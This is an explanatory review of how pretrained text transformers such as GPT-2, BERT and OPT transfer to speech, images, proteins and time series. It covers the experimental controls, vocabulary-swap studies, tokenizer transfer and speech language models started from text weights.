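# Transferring pretrained language models to speech, images and other non-text inputs: what transfers and why

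## How a text model is moved to new inputs and how transfer is measured

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in a large body of text. Researchers can also feed it other inputs, such as recorded speech, photographs, protein sequences or hourly electricity meter readings. Sometimes the network then learns a task on the new input faster or better than a network of the same design that was not trained on text. Researchers call this cross-modal transfer, where a modality is a kind of input. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as a way in which people or instruments perceive or express something, and they rank modalities from raw (the signal from a microphone) to abstract (the words in that signal).

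Two papers from March 2021 opened this line of research. In *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?*, Kao and Lee (2021) applied Google's text model BERT to proteins, DNA and music. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) applied OpenAI's GPT-2 to bit strings, images and proteins. Other groups disputed some of the findings within months. Much of the argument since then has been about which weights to train, what to measure, and what to compare the text-trained network with.

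### The parts of a transformer

BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Transformers work on tokens, which a tokenizer makes by cutting text into words and pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a table with one row of trained numbers for each vocabulary entry, and it turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a second vector, the positional embedding, that depends on the token's place in the sequence, because the later layers would otherwise have little record of word order. For inputs that aren't vocabulary items, such as a patch of sixteen pixels, a linear map replaces the table. It multiplies the pixel values by a matrix of trained numbers to produce a vector of the same length.

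The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the smallest GPT-2, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Attention carries information from one position to another. For every token *i*, it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query with the key of each token *j* that token *i* can attend to, using the score *qᵢ·kⱼ/√d*, where *d* is the length of the key. It then converts the scores into proportions that sum to one and mixes the values in those proportions. In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", this lets the vector for "it" take in information from "glass". The feedforward layer transforms each position's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

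Before each of these layers, layer norm brings the vector to a standard size and then applies a trained scale and shift. At the top of the stack, the output layer, another linear map, turns the final vector into scores, one for each vocabulary entry or, in classification, one for each class. The attention and feedforward layers make up the backbone, which holds nearly all of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

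GPT-2 learned from text by next-token prediction. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of guesses, each made from what came before:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the network gave to the tokens that actually came next, so it falls as those probabilities rise. Papers on speech often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the network is about as unsure as someone choosing evenly among six options. BERT learned by masked-word prediction, in which the training program hides some of the tokens and the network fills the gaps using the words on both sides. Neither method needs human labels. In both, the training program calculates after each batch of text which way to move every weight to reduce the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far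 the weights move.

### Which weights change

Frozen transfer keeps the backbone's text-trained weights and trains only small parts around them. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 new input and output layers, and trained those together with the layer-norm scales and shifts and the positional embeddings. To sort small photographs into ten classes, they trained roughly 107,000 of the network's 124 million weights, or 0.086%. Patches of a photograph can affect one another only through attention, which stays fixed, so any comparison between patches must use connections learned from text. Frozen transfer is therefore a strict test of what the backbone already computes, but it leaves the network very little room to adapt.

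Full fine-tuning changes every weight, usually on a small set of labelled examples. Kao and Lee reused BERT's embedding layer by assigning each amino acid at random to an ordinary word piece in BERT's vocabulary, so a protein reached the network as a meaningless string of word pieces. They then added a new classifier on top and trained the whole network.

In *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*, Hassid, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a warm start with continued training. They replaced the text vocabulary with discrete speech units (a few hundred cluster labels, one for each 20 to 40 milliseconds of audio) and gave the network a new, random embedding table for them. The backbone started from its text-trained weights. They then trained all the weights to predict the next token, as before, on about 150,000 hours of speech without transcripts. Full fine-tuning is strictly a warm start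 too, since it also begins from text-trained weights, but it continues with a labelled task instead of more pretraining on a large corpus. A cold start trains the same architecture from random weights.

There are options between freezing the whole language model and training all of it, and developers combine them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on the audio model Audex, describes training in stages. The first stage trains only the embeddings of the new audio tokens and keeps the language model and its text embeddings frozen. When the developers also trained the text embeddings, the model started the next stage with lower text scores, which partly recovered but never matched those of the version with frozen text embeddings.

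### What counts as a gain

The simplest measure of transfer is accuracy or loss at the end of training. Another is training speed. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the number of steps a randomly initialised network needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the pretrained network needs. The ratio was 6.8 for one small language model that was fully fine-tuned on time series.

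A third measure is the amount of data needed. Hassid and colleagues found that a warm start on a tenth of their speech data did as well as or better than a cold start on all of it. A network that learns quickly also does well on a short run, so speed is easily confused with needing less data. To separate the two, Kao and Lee trained a pretrained and an initially untrained network on 1% of their non-text data until both had a training loss of almost zero, then compared them on held-out examples. Any remaining difference could not come from one network being further through its training.

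Whether a model can access facts it learned from text has to be tested separately. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, wrote 282 short prompts with one clear answer each and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. They paired each true sentence with a false one whose answer comes from the same category, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the true sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores about 50%.

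A gain on one of these measures need not bring a gain on another. Pretrained weights may speed up early training without improving the final result, since a model trained from scratch may catch up, depending on when the experimenters stop training. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) trained every speech model for 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Starting from text weights helped all of the models early on, but by the end the size of the benefit varied from model to model. Similarly, pretrained weights can supply regularities that a small dataset can't teach, but a large dataset may teach them anyway.

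After a text model is trained on speech, its weights may still contain the name of the French capital, but the model must also learn to connect speech units to that fact, and training on speech alone may never teach it to do so. In 2023, Hassid and colleagues found that starting from a text model made training faster and reduced the data needed, but they saw no major transfer of semantic knowledge. Later models trained on sequences that mix speech and text do better on tests of meaning.

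Different measures of transfer can disagree within one experiment. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text Tokens*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 1.7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, mostly of audio with transcripts. One started from Qwen3's text weights (the warm start) and the other from random weights (the cold start). The warm start scored higher on HellaSwag, a written test of common sense (47.1% against 44.5%), but it got 17.3% of words wrong when transcribing speech, compared with 7.0% for the cold start. The two were about equal on tests of whether a model can tell real spoken words from invented ones. Manakul and colleagues recommend the cold start for general audio work, partly because the warm start's loss kept spiking during training, but say that a builder who needs knowledge or reasoning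 might choose differently.

### What to compare it with

The most demanding control is usually a network trained from scratch with its own tuned learning rate. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high, and the network barely changes in the time allowed if it is too low. The best rate for a pretrained network is often a poor one for a random network. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the tasks that Lu and colleagues had used, trying learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and picking the best for each setup on separate validation data. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 nearly throughout, just below the rate at which accuracy drops sharply for networks that train all their weights. With a lower rate, the ranking on these tasks reversed. The size of the control needs the same care, since a twelve-layer network trained from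 scratch on a small dataset may overfit where a three-layer one would not.

The random-weights control repeats frozen transfer with an untrained backbone to show how much the architecture achieves alone. This can be a good deal, because even random attention mixes information between positions, and the trained input and output layers can exploit the mixture. Lu and colleagues also tried a backbone of random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's trained weights. If that network did as well as GPT-2, the benefit of pretraining would come from the scale of the weights, not from anything the model learned from text.

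Another control is to pretrain on something other than text, to test whether text in particular matters. Lu and colleagues tried backbones pretrained on bit strings and on images. Hassid and colleagues initialized a speech model from ImageGPT, which OpenAI had trained to generate images, and it did worse than a randomly initialized one. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) tests transfer in the opposite direction by training a transformer first on music, then on poetry, then on prose. It compares recorded piano performances with rule-generated music in the same token format, to separate the effect of real music from the effect of any orderly sequence.

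The last control removes the language model. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) did this to three popular forecasting systems in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* In one version, they sent the encoded input straight to the final layer. In the others, they replaced the language model with a single untrained attention layer or a single untrained transformer block, which they trained along with the rest of the system. This comparison matters to someone paying for the computing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that if the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning budget changes at the same time, the experiment compares two different systems and does not measure what language pretraining contributed.

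An example illustrates how much the choice matters. Suppose an engineer wants to sort vibration recordings from factory motors into ten kinds of fault and tries frozen transfer with GPT-2. All numbers in the table are invented.

| Network | What trains | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-trained backbone, frozen | Input and output layers, layer norms, positional embeddings | 70% |
| Random backbone, frozen | The same parts | 58% |
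| Cold start, learning rate copied from the frozen run | Everything | 66% |
| Cold start, own tuned learning rate | Everything | 80% |
| Language model removed | Input and output layers | 71% |

GPT-2 is twelve points better than the random backbone, and a paper that reported only those two results could claim that pretraining on text teaches a network something about motors. GPT-2 is also four points better than the first cold start, which would support an even more striking claim. After the engineer tunes the cold start, however, GPT-2 is ten points behind it, and removing the language model altogether does not hurt performance.

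The removal row shows that having no backbone works better here than having a frozen random one. The random backbone garbles the signal, so beating it in the random-weights row only shows that GPT-2 garbles the signal less. Frozen GPT-2 also scores ten points below the tuned cold start, but this doesn't prove that the text weights are worthless, because the cold start adjusts all of its weights and the frozen network adjusts less than a thousandth of them. To find out what the text weights are worth as a starting point, the engineer would have to unfreeze GPT-2, tune its learning rate too, and compare it with the tuned cold start. Suppose that this warm start also ends at 80% but passes 75% in a quarter of the steps (these numbers are also invented). Then text pretraining has made training faster without improving final accuracy.

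Real experiments have given similar results. On all four tasks that Rothermel and colleagues reran, frozen GPT-2 beat a frozen random copy but lost to tuned training from scratch. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, tested a forecasting system on 17 datasets with a pretrained language model, a randomly initialized one, and none. With the backbone frozen, the random version did worse than both the pretrained version and the version without a language model on all 17 datasets. The pretrained version beat the one without a language model on 12, which still favors the language model, but much less strongly than the comparison with the random version.

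### Four explanations and a null view

The null view is that nothing useful transfers, and that the reported gains come from weak controls, the architecture, or extra layers that don't depend on a pretrained model. If so, the pretrained model's lead should vanish once the model trained from scratch has its own learning rate and the version without a language model is tuned with the same care. Tan and colleagues took roughly this position on forecasting in 2024, after finding that their stripped-down versions matched or beat the originals in most comparisons. Qiu and colleagues reply that those tests were too small and too narrow, because training and testing mostly used the same source of data. The null view can also be true of one task or setup and false of the next, so nobody can settle it for cross-modal transfer as a whole.

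The better-starting-point explanation is that pretraining makes a network's weights easier to train, regardless of what they encode. Roger and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. They computed the direction in which each of 32 different time series would push a network's weights. In a pretrained network those directions agreed from the first step. In a random one they showed almost no agreement until between step 64 and step 256, when its loss began to fall. They concede that they cannot fully separate this effect from the plain statistics of the initial weights. If a better starting point were the whole explanation, most of the gain should disappear when the backbone is frozen, because its weights are no longer trained. A little might survive, because the training signal still passes back through the frozen layers to reach the input layer.

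According to the general-sequence-processing explanation, predicting text builds operations that work on any sequence, such as finding and copying an earlier token that matches the current one, or comparing two tokens far apart. If so, a text-trained backbone should help even on sequences that have no meaning and look nothing like language. Lu and colleagues used such a task, in which the network receives five long strings of bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to fill in the hidden bits.

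Under the narrower shared-structure explanation, text training helps when the new data resembles language in form, for instance in having nested parts or grammar-like patterns. Lu and colleagues suggested this for proteins, which are also sequences of discrete units. If this is right, the gain should increase with the resemblance, so proteins should benefit more than rows of pixels. This explanation is easily confused with general sequence processing, because most real data shares some structure with language. Roger and colleagues, who call the transfer they observe "geometric rather than semantic", combine parts of both explanations. They argue that text contains repetition, trends and periodic patterns, and that forecasting reuses the directions in which the network represents them.

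Under the shared-content explanation, knowledge from text applies directly to a new input, such as speech, because that input carries the same words or meanings. *Better Together* (2025) extends this reasoning to images, arguing that if images and text reflect the same things in the world, weights trained on one should be a useful starting point for the other. Its experiment puts BERT's weights into an image classifier. If the shared-content explanation is right, a model should be able to use facts it learned from text when it processes the new input. For example, a model that has read the name of the French capital should also recognise it in a spoken sentence.

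More than one of these explanations can be true, and they are hardest to tell apart for speech. Recorded speech contains words, grammar and an order in time, and a network may also learn more easily when it starts from pretrained weights. Researchers can learn more from a gain on random bits, which have no meaning to share with text and hardly any structure.

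## English with its words swapped

To swap the words in English text, an experimenter chooses a rule that replaces every token with another, such as "river" with "seven", and applies it to a whole dataset. The rule is one-to-one, so anyone who has it can undo it. Grammar, word order and repetition stay in place, but whatever a pretrained network has learned about "seven" is now misleading. The swap makes no difference to a network that starts with random weights, because every token is an arbitrary label to it. If the pretrained network still does better, its advantage must come from something other than knowing the words.

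### BERT on shifted English

Kao and Lee ran this test in 2021, before they turned to proteins, DNA and music. They replaced word piece number *i* in BERT's vocabulary with piece number

T(i) = (i + 1000) mod D

where *D* is the size of the vocabulary and "mod *D*" sends the last thousand pieces back to the start of the list. Under this rule "his healthy sense of satire is light and fun..." becomes "canadian franzme 1988pia leader watch sports czech at at at", with each full stop turning into "at". They applied the rule to eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests, and fine-tuned all of BERT's weights on the result.

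BERT averaged 80.9 on ordinary GLUE and 66.6 on the shifted version, where a network trained from scratch averaged 53.2. A random one-to-one mapping gave almost the same scores (65.9 for BERT and 52.7 from scratch), so BERT wasn't exploiting the regularity of the shift. Kao and Lee also used the optimizer and learning rate that worked best for the network trained from scratch, which answers the objection that Rothermel and colleagues raised against the GPT-2 experiments. However, that network had all twelve layers and may have overfitted the smaller tasks.

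More than half of the gap comes from one task, STS-B, in which the network rates how similar two sentences are. BERT scored 77.8 on it and the cold start scored 8.3. Without STS-B, the average gap shrinks from 13.4 points to about 6.5. BERT also led on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (80.0 against 61.1). The cold start did slightly better on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive (81.0 against 79.6). Every network scored zero on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

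The tasks with large gains all involve a pair of sentences. A network can partly solve these by checking which tokens occur in both sentences, whatever the tokens mean, whereas judging a single review requires knowing words like "dull". This fits the general-sequence-processing explanation, although Kao and Lee did not design the experiment to test it. A BERT pretrained on Chinese text averaged 66.4 on shifted GLUE, so the benefit does not seem to depend on pretraining on English.

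Pretrained word vectors help BERT even when they are attached to the wrong words. Kao and Lee kept BERT's pretrained backbone, gave it fresh random word vectors, and fine-tuned it on ordinary GLUE. It averaged 55.9, which is barely above the cold start and 10.7 points below BERT with pretrained vectors attached to the wrong words. This may be only because the pretrained vectors have the size and spread that the first attention layer learned to work with, which fresh vectors may not. A direct test would draw random vectors with the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones, as Lu and colleagues did for the weights of GPT-2's backbone.

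### Which tasks survive the swap

Wu, Liu and Potts (2021), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, swapped whole words within each dataset's vocabulary in two ways. The frequency-matched method replaces a word with one that is about as common and has the same number of word pieces, turning "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" into "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". The random method ignores frequency and turns the same phrase into "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper".

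They fine-tuned BERT on six tasks, four of which assign one label to a whole text. SST-3 covers the sentiment of film reviews, SNLI whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI questions and answers, and MRPC paraphrase. The other two tasks label every word, one with its part of speech and the other with whether it belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, starting from pretrained GloVe word vectors. Scores are out of 100.

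| Task | BERT, English | BERT, frequency-matched swap | BERT, random swap | LSTM, English | LSTM, frequency-matched swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | 71 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 57 |
| SNLI | 91 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 72 |
| QNLI | 91 | 82 | 79 | 68 | 62 |
| MRPC | 86 | 82 | 78 | 72 | 69 |
| Parts of speech | 97 | 86 | 81 | 85 | 80 |
| Names | 95 | 74 | 72 | 75 | 61 |

BERT kept most of its performance on the four classification tasks. Its largest fall under the frequency-matched swap was on QNLI, from 91 to 82, a drop of 9.89%. On all four tasks, BERT on swapped text beat the LSTM on ordinary English. BERT did worse at labelling individual words, losing 21 points on names and ending just below the LSTM's score on ordinary English. Wu, Liu and Potts suggest that these labelling tasks depend more on word identity. A sentence usually contains several clues to its overall label, so a classifier can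 miss some and still get the label right, but a labeller has to judge every word, including words whose replacements did not appear in training.

A large network might also do well on swapped text by learning the new vocabulary from the fine-tuning data. One experiment tested this by training BERTs of different depths from random weights and comparing each with a pretrained BERT cut down to the same number of layers. On classification, the pretrained networks did better at every depth, and their lead was larger in the deeper networks. On the two labelling tasks, the pretrained and random networks scored nearly the same, so pretraining contributed little to BERT's 86 on parts of speech. The LSTM did not transfer anything, since its scores on swapped text were within a point of each other with and without the GloVe vectors.

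The comparison somewhat favours pretraining. Wu, Liu and Potts trained the random networks for up to 500 passes through the data, or 5,000 for the small MRPC dataset, but tried only one learning rate. For pretrained BERT, they tried seven and used the best. The gap on classification is therefore probably real but may be overstated.

They also froze BERT and trained only the classifier on top, and scores on swapped text dropped sharply on three tasks. This test is harsher than Lu and colleagues' frozen transfer because it also freezes the embedding layer, so the network cannot correct its word vectors. We can therefore infer little from the drop about what the backbone could do with better vectors.

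Word frequency explains a small part of the result. BERT lost 1 to 4 more points with random swapping than with frequency-matched swapping on classification, 5 more on part-of-speech tagging and 2 more on recognizing names. Pretrained vectors partly reflect how common a word is, and a frequency-matched swap preserves that information. Matching by frequency might also preserve some meaning, for instance by replacing "good" with "great". To check this, Wu, Liu and Potts tested a bag-of-words classifier trained on ordinary English on the swapped sentences. Its performance collapsed, so the swaps had destroyed the link between words and labels.

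### Changing one thing at a time

A foreign language differs from English in word order, vocabulary and how well the tokenizer splits its words. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) altered English in one of these ways at a time. It tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, and XLM-R, a multilingual model. Each model either went straight to fine-tuning on the altered GLUE tasks or first continued its masked-word training on 15 million tokens of Wikipedia text altered in the same way, about 0.45% as much text as RoBERTa originally trained on.

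The models recovered from most changes of word order. RoBERTa scored 88 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning, it scored 86 when the noun and verb phrases followed French or Japanese order, 85 with every sentence reversed and 82 with the words in random order. CoLA was the exception, as one would expect of a test of grammar. With French order, RoBERTa's CoLA score fell from 58 to 16, and continued pretraining raised it only to 45.

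Changes to the embedding layer did much more harm. Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou either replaced the word vectors with new random ones or shuffled them among the words. With direct fine-tuning, shuffled vectors did better than random ones, which agrees with Kao and Lee's result. After the 15 million tokens of extra training, the difference disappeared, and both versions scored 72 or 73 on MNLI, far below the original 88. Pretrained vectors thus seem to help at first even when they are assigned to the wrong words, but more training removes the advantage.

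They also replaced the tokenizer, which requires a new embedding table. Some replacements split words poorly, such as a Dutch one that turns "tension" into "te n sion". After continued pretraining, MNLI scores ranged from 69 to 73 across tokenizers, so the quality of the splitting hardly mattered while the embeddings were bad.

*Oolong* concludes that models cannot recover from a changed vocabulary, while Wu, Liu and Potts had reported considerable transfer a year earlier. Their measurements nearly agree. QNLI accuracy on swapped text was 80% for Kao and Lee, 79% or 82% for Wu, Liu and Potts, and 82% to 83% in *Oolong* after the extra pretraining. The papers differ in the baseline they compare these numbers with. In Kao and Lee's experiment, pretraining raised QNLI accuracy by about 30 points in ordinary English, and swapping the words removed 11 of them. Transfer therefore looks considerable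 next to an untrained network, which scores 19 points lower, and poor to someone moving an English model to a new language, who loses 11 points.

### Working out the swap from context

In these experiments the network learned its new vocabulary by adjusting weights. A network can also infer what a token means from the text around it. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, took this to the limit with a model that must give a sequence the same probability under every one-to-one swap π:

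p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ))

A transformer with 150 million weights was trained from scratch with new random token vectors for every training sequence. Each token kept its vector within a sequence but got a different one in the next, so the model could not learn fixed word identities. If the tokens are letters, such a model must treat "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as equally likely, because the second is the first with its letters consistently swapped.

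The model nonetheless learned to predict English. After 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model of the same size. A small network trained on its final layer's output recovered the key of a substitution cipher with 99.6% precision by the end of the sequence. Huang and colleagues also proved that the context length needed to predict within a given error of the true distribution grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 130 characters is therefore easy to decode from one passage, but a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces is not, because most of the pieces appear once or never in 512 tokens. A GLUE sentence is far too short for BERT to decode the vocabulary from that sentence alone, so BERT needs the fine-tuning data.

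Recent pretrained models can do a little of this decoding without any special training. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts containing solved examples and a new example to answer, all with part of the vocabulary swapped. In one condition, each swapped token always had the same replacement. In the other, the replacement was random at each occurrence, so there was nothing to decode. With 60% of the vocabulary swapped and 20 solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews correctly 72.3% of the time with consistent replacements and 64.7% with random ones. With 50 examples, the gap grew to about 10 points. Across four models and four datasets, the gap was usually smaller, and it was slightly negative in two cases. A 70-billion-weight Llama scored higher but had no larger gap.

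Models do far better if the grammatical words stay in place. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all content words with nonsense and had language models reconstruct the original. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". A full swap also removes "he", "a" and the ending "-ed", so a model has much less information to work from.

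Kim and Kang (2026), in *AlienLM*, updated the 2021 test to let a customer send text to an AI company in a private language. They swapped the whole vocabulary and fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on the result. With a random swap, the models kept 48% to 73% of their normal average over seven benchmarks. These percentages overstate how much the models retained, because versions without any fine-tuning kept 35% to 40%, mostly by guessing at multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang swapped tokens only with others that had similar vectors, the models kept 82% to 87%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, three of the four models scored at or near the 25% expected from guessing after a random swap. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 79% to 23% on MMLU but kept its full score on school arithmetic problems. The fine-tuning itself may have taught some arithmetic, since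 two models in the similar-vector version beat their original scores on that test.

### What the embedding layer and the backbone each carry

Developers face a version of this problem whenever they give an existing model a new tokenizer. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, added more than 80,000 tokens to Google's Gemma 3 12B to make it more efficient in Ukrainian. They froze the backbone and the old word vectors and trained only the new vectors, aiming to make the attention layers behave as they had with the old tokenizer. After seven hours of training, the model scored 77.27 on Ukrainian multiple-choice tests, against 78.18 originally, and 11.81 on tests of translation and summarising, against 12.68. With untrained vectors estimated from related old tokens, it scored at most 54 and 2. In this case, replacing part of the embedding layer without changing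 the backbone recovered nearly all of the original performance.

The layer and the backbone do have to match. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) roughly doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-weight model, setting each new token's vector to the average of the vectors for the old tokens that made it up. This lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks by 5.8 points. Training only the new vectors recovered 4.8 points, and training the whole model recovered the rest. When they trained the old vectors too but kept the backbone frozen, the model kept its multiple-choice score on MMLU but began to repeat itself, and its score on a programming test fell from 43.9 to 1.8. The model uses one table for both input and output, and Smith and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the old vectors drifted away from the values the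 frozen backbone had been trained to work with. Starting values matter in speech recognition as well. In *BuzzASR* (2026), recognisers with a new tokenizer had a median character error rate of 7.4 when their new vectors were derived from old ones and 15.1 when the vectors were random.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts learned in one vocabulary carry over to another. They trained models from random weights on two copies of English, A and B, that differed only in the number assigned to each token. They mixed in documents about invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy. They estimated how much reading a fact once in B improved answers in A, as a percentage of the improvement from reading it once in A. If a reading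 in A adds two points of accuracy in A and a reading in B adds one, the score is 50%.

The score was −2.6%, which is within noise of zero, and −1.5% for a model of 7 billion weights. The model had learned English twice and kept the two sets of facts apart. The two embedding tables had similar shapes, and a linear map could largely align them, but the vectors for matching words did not correspond. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share a fifth of each vector, the score rose to 8.6%, and with half shared it rose to 82.7%. Giving matching tokens identical vectors only at the start produced a slightly lower score, 78.6%, because training then pulled them apart.

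This seems to conflict with the Ukrainian result, where new tokens did gain access to Gemma's existing knowledge. The frozen backbone probably explains the difference. New vectors in a frozen network can reduce the loss only by triggering computations that already exist, which pushes them towards the vectors of the old words. A network that trains everything at once can learn separate computations for the second vocabulary.

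The backbone therefore seems to contain operations that work on unfamiliar tokens, and BERT could use them after modest fine-tuning. BERT's stored facts are harder to access, because each new token needs a vector close to that of the word it replaces, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Discrete speech units have the same problem, because Hassid and colleagues also gave them new random vectors.

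## Speech models started from text models

When an experimenter swaps the words in English text, each token still stands for a word or part of one. A speech token covers only 20 to 40 milliseconds of audio, less than most single speech sounds, so a text-trained network must learn a new vocabulary and read a dozen or more tokens for each word. In 2023, Hassid and colleagues tested whether starting from text weights still helps under these conditions. Later researchers often use their method, TWIST, as a baseline for their own speech models.

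### How a recording becomes tokens

Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021). The procedure starts with a speech encoder, most often HuBERT, a transformer trained on recordings without transcripts. HuBERT is trained much like BERT, but it predicts hidden stretches of sound instead of hidden words. It produces a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio.

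The second step, k-means clustering, turns these vectors into a small vocabulary. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Every frame of new audio then gets the number of its nearest centre. Lakhotia and colleagues used 50, 100 or 200 centres, and Hassid and colleagues used up to 500. A program then deletes immediate repeats, so that 7 7 7 40 40 12 becomes 7 40 12. This shortens the sequence but discards how long each sound lasted.

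HuBERT normally gives 50 vectors a second, but Hassid and colleagues also trained a version that gives 25. At 120 words a minute, a word lasts about half a second and takes 12 to 25 units before the program deletes repeats. Their 150,000 hours of speech came to 9 billion tokens at the lower rate, or about eight per word.

Clustering discards information, and this seems to help. In *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022) trained BERT on speech and tested whether it gave a real word a higher probability than an invented one. It did so 80% of the time when its inputs were cluster numbers and 60% when they were the original vectors. The network given vectors did worse partly because its inputs and targets came from the same layer of the encoder, which made the training task too easy. With inputs from a lower layer, it reached 77%. Nguyen and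 colleagues think clustering removes background noise and the speaker's identity, which a language model doesn't need.

Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, matched units to phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and found that each unit tends to specialise in one phoneme. Several units share each phoneme, though, and Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024), in *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, showed that these differ according to the sounds on either side. For example, the vowels in "cat" and "can" may get different units. The centres of units that share a phoneme lie close together in the encoder's space, but a new random embedding table puts all 500 units at arbitrary distances from one another. The network then has to learn from the data which units are variants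 of the same sound.

### Three tests for speech models

Perplexity depends on the number and length of the units, so researchers cannot use it to compare models with different tokenizers. Instead, they use tests made of pairs of recordings, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct recording a higher average log-probability per token, and guessing gets 50% of pairs right.

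- sWUGGY pairs a real word with an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick". The test's designers matched the two on how common their sounds and pairs of sounds are. Some papers count only words that occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, which raises the score by about ten points.
- sBLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "he loves it" and "he love it".
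- Spoken StoryCloze, which Hassid and colleagues made with a speech synthesiser, consists of five-sentence stories with a right and a wrong last sentence. In the fine-grained version the wrong ending is on topic but makes less sense. In the topic version it comes from a different story. People score 79.9% on the first and 90.2% on the second.

*Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) questions whether sWUGGY and sBLIMP measure knowledge of words and grammar. A speech model assigns a probability to a particular recording, which may depend on the voice or intonation as well as the words. The objection matters most for absolute scores, because when warm-started and cold-started models are scored on the same recordings, any quirk of the voice affects both, though perhaps not equally.

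### What text weights added in TWIST

Hassid and colleagues started with OPT, Meta's family of text models, gave each model a randomly initialized embedding table for speech units, and then trained the whole model on speech. They tuned the learning rate separately for warm starts (from OPT) and cold starts (from random weights). The results below use a vocabulary of 500 speech units at 25 units per second, and the sWUGGY scores cover only words that appear in LibriSpeech.

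| Model | Start | Share of speech data | Perplexity | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Cold | 100% | 6.81 | 77.74 | 54.27 |
| OPT-125M | Warm | 10% | 6.52 | 80.08 | 55.45 |
| OPT-125M | Warm | 100% | 6.50 | 80.57 | 55.43 |
| OPT-350M | Cold | 100% | 6.65 | 79.44 | 54.84 |
| OPT-350M | Warm | 10% | 6.41 | 81.23 | 56.08 |
| OPT-350M | Warm | 100% | 6.25 | 81.42 | 56.20 |
| OPT-1.3B | Cold | 100% | 6.20 | 81.94 | 56.52 |
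| OPT-1.3B | Warm | 10% | 6.19 | 82.28 | 56.81 |
| OPT-1.3B | Warm | 100% | 5.93 | 82.49 | 57.05 |

The tenfold saving in data held at every model size. With 350 million weights, the warm-started model also reached the cold-started model's perplexity in about a quarter of the updates. Its final gains were modest, at two points on sWUGGY and 1.4 on sBLIMP, and the sBLIMP scores stayed within a few points of chance.

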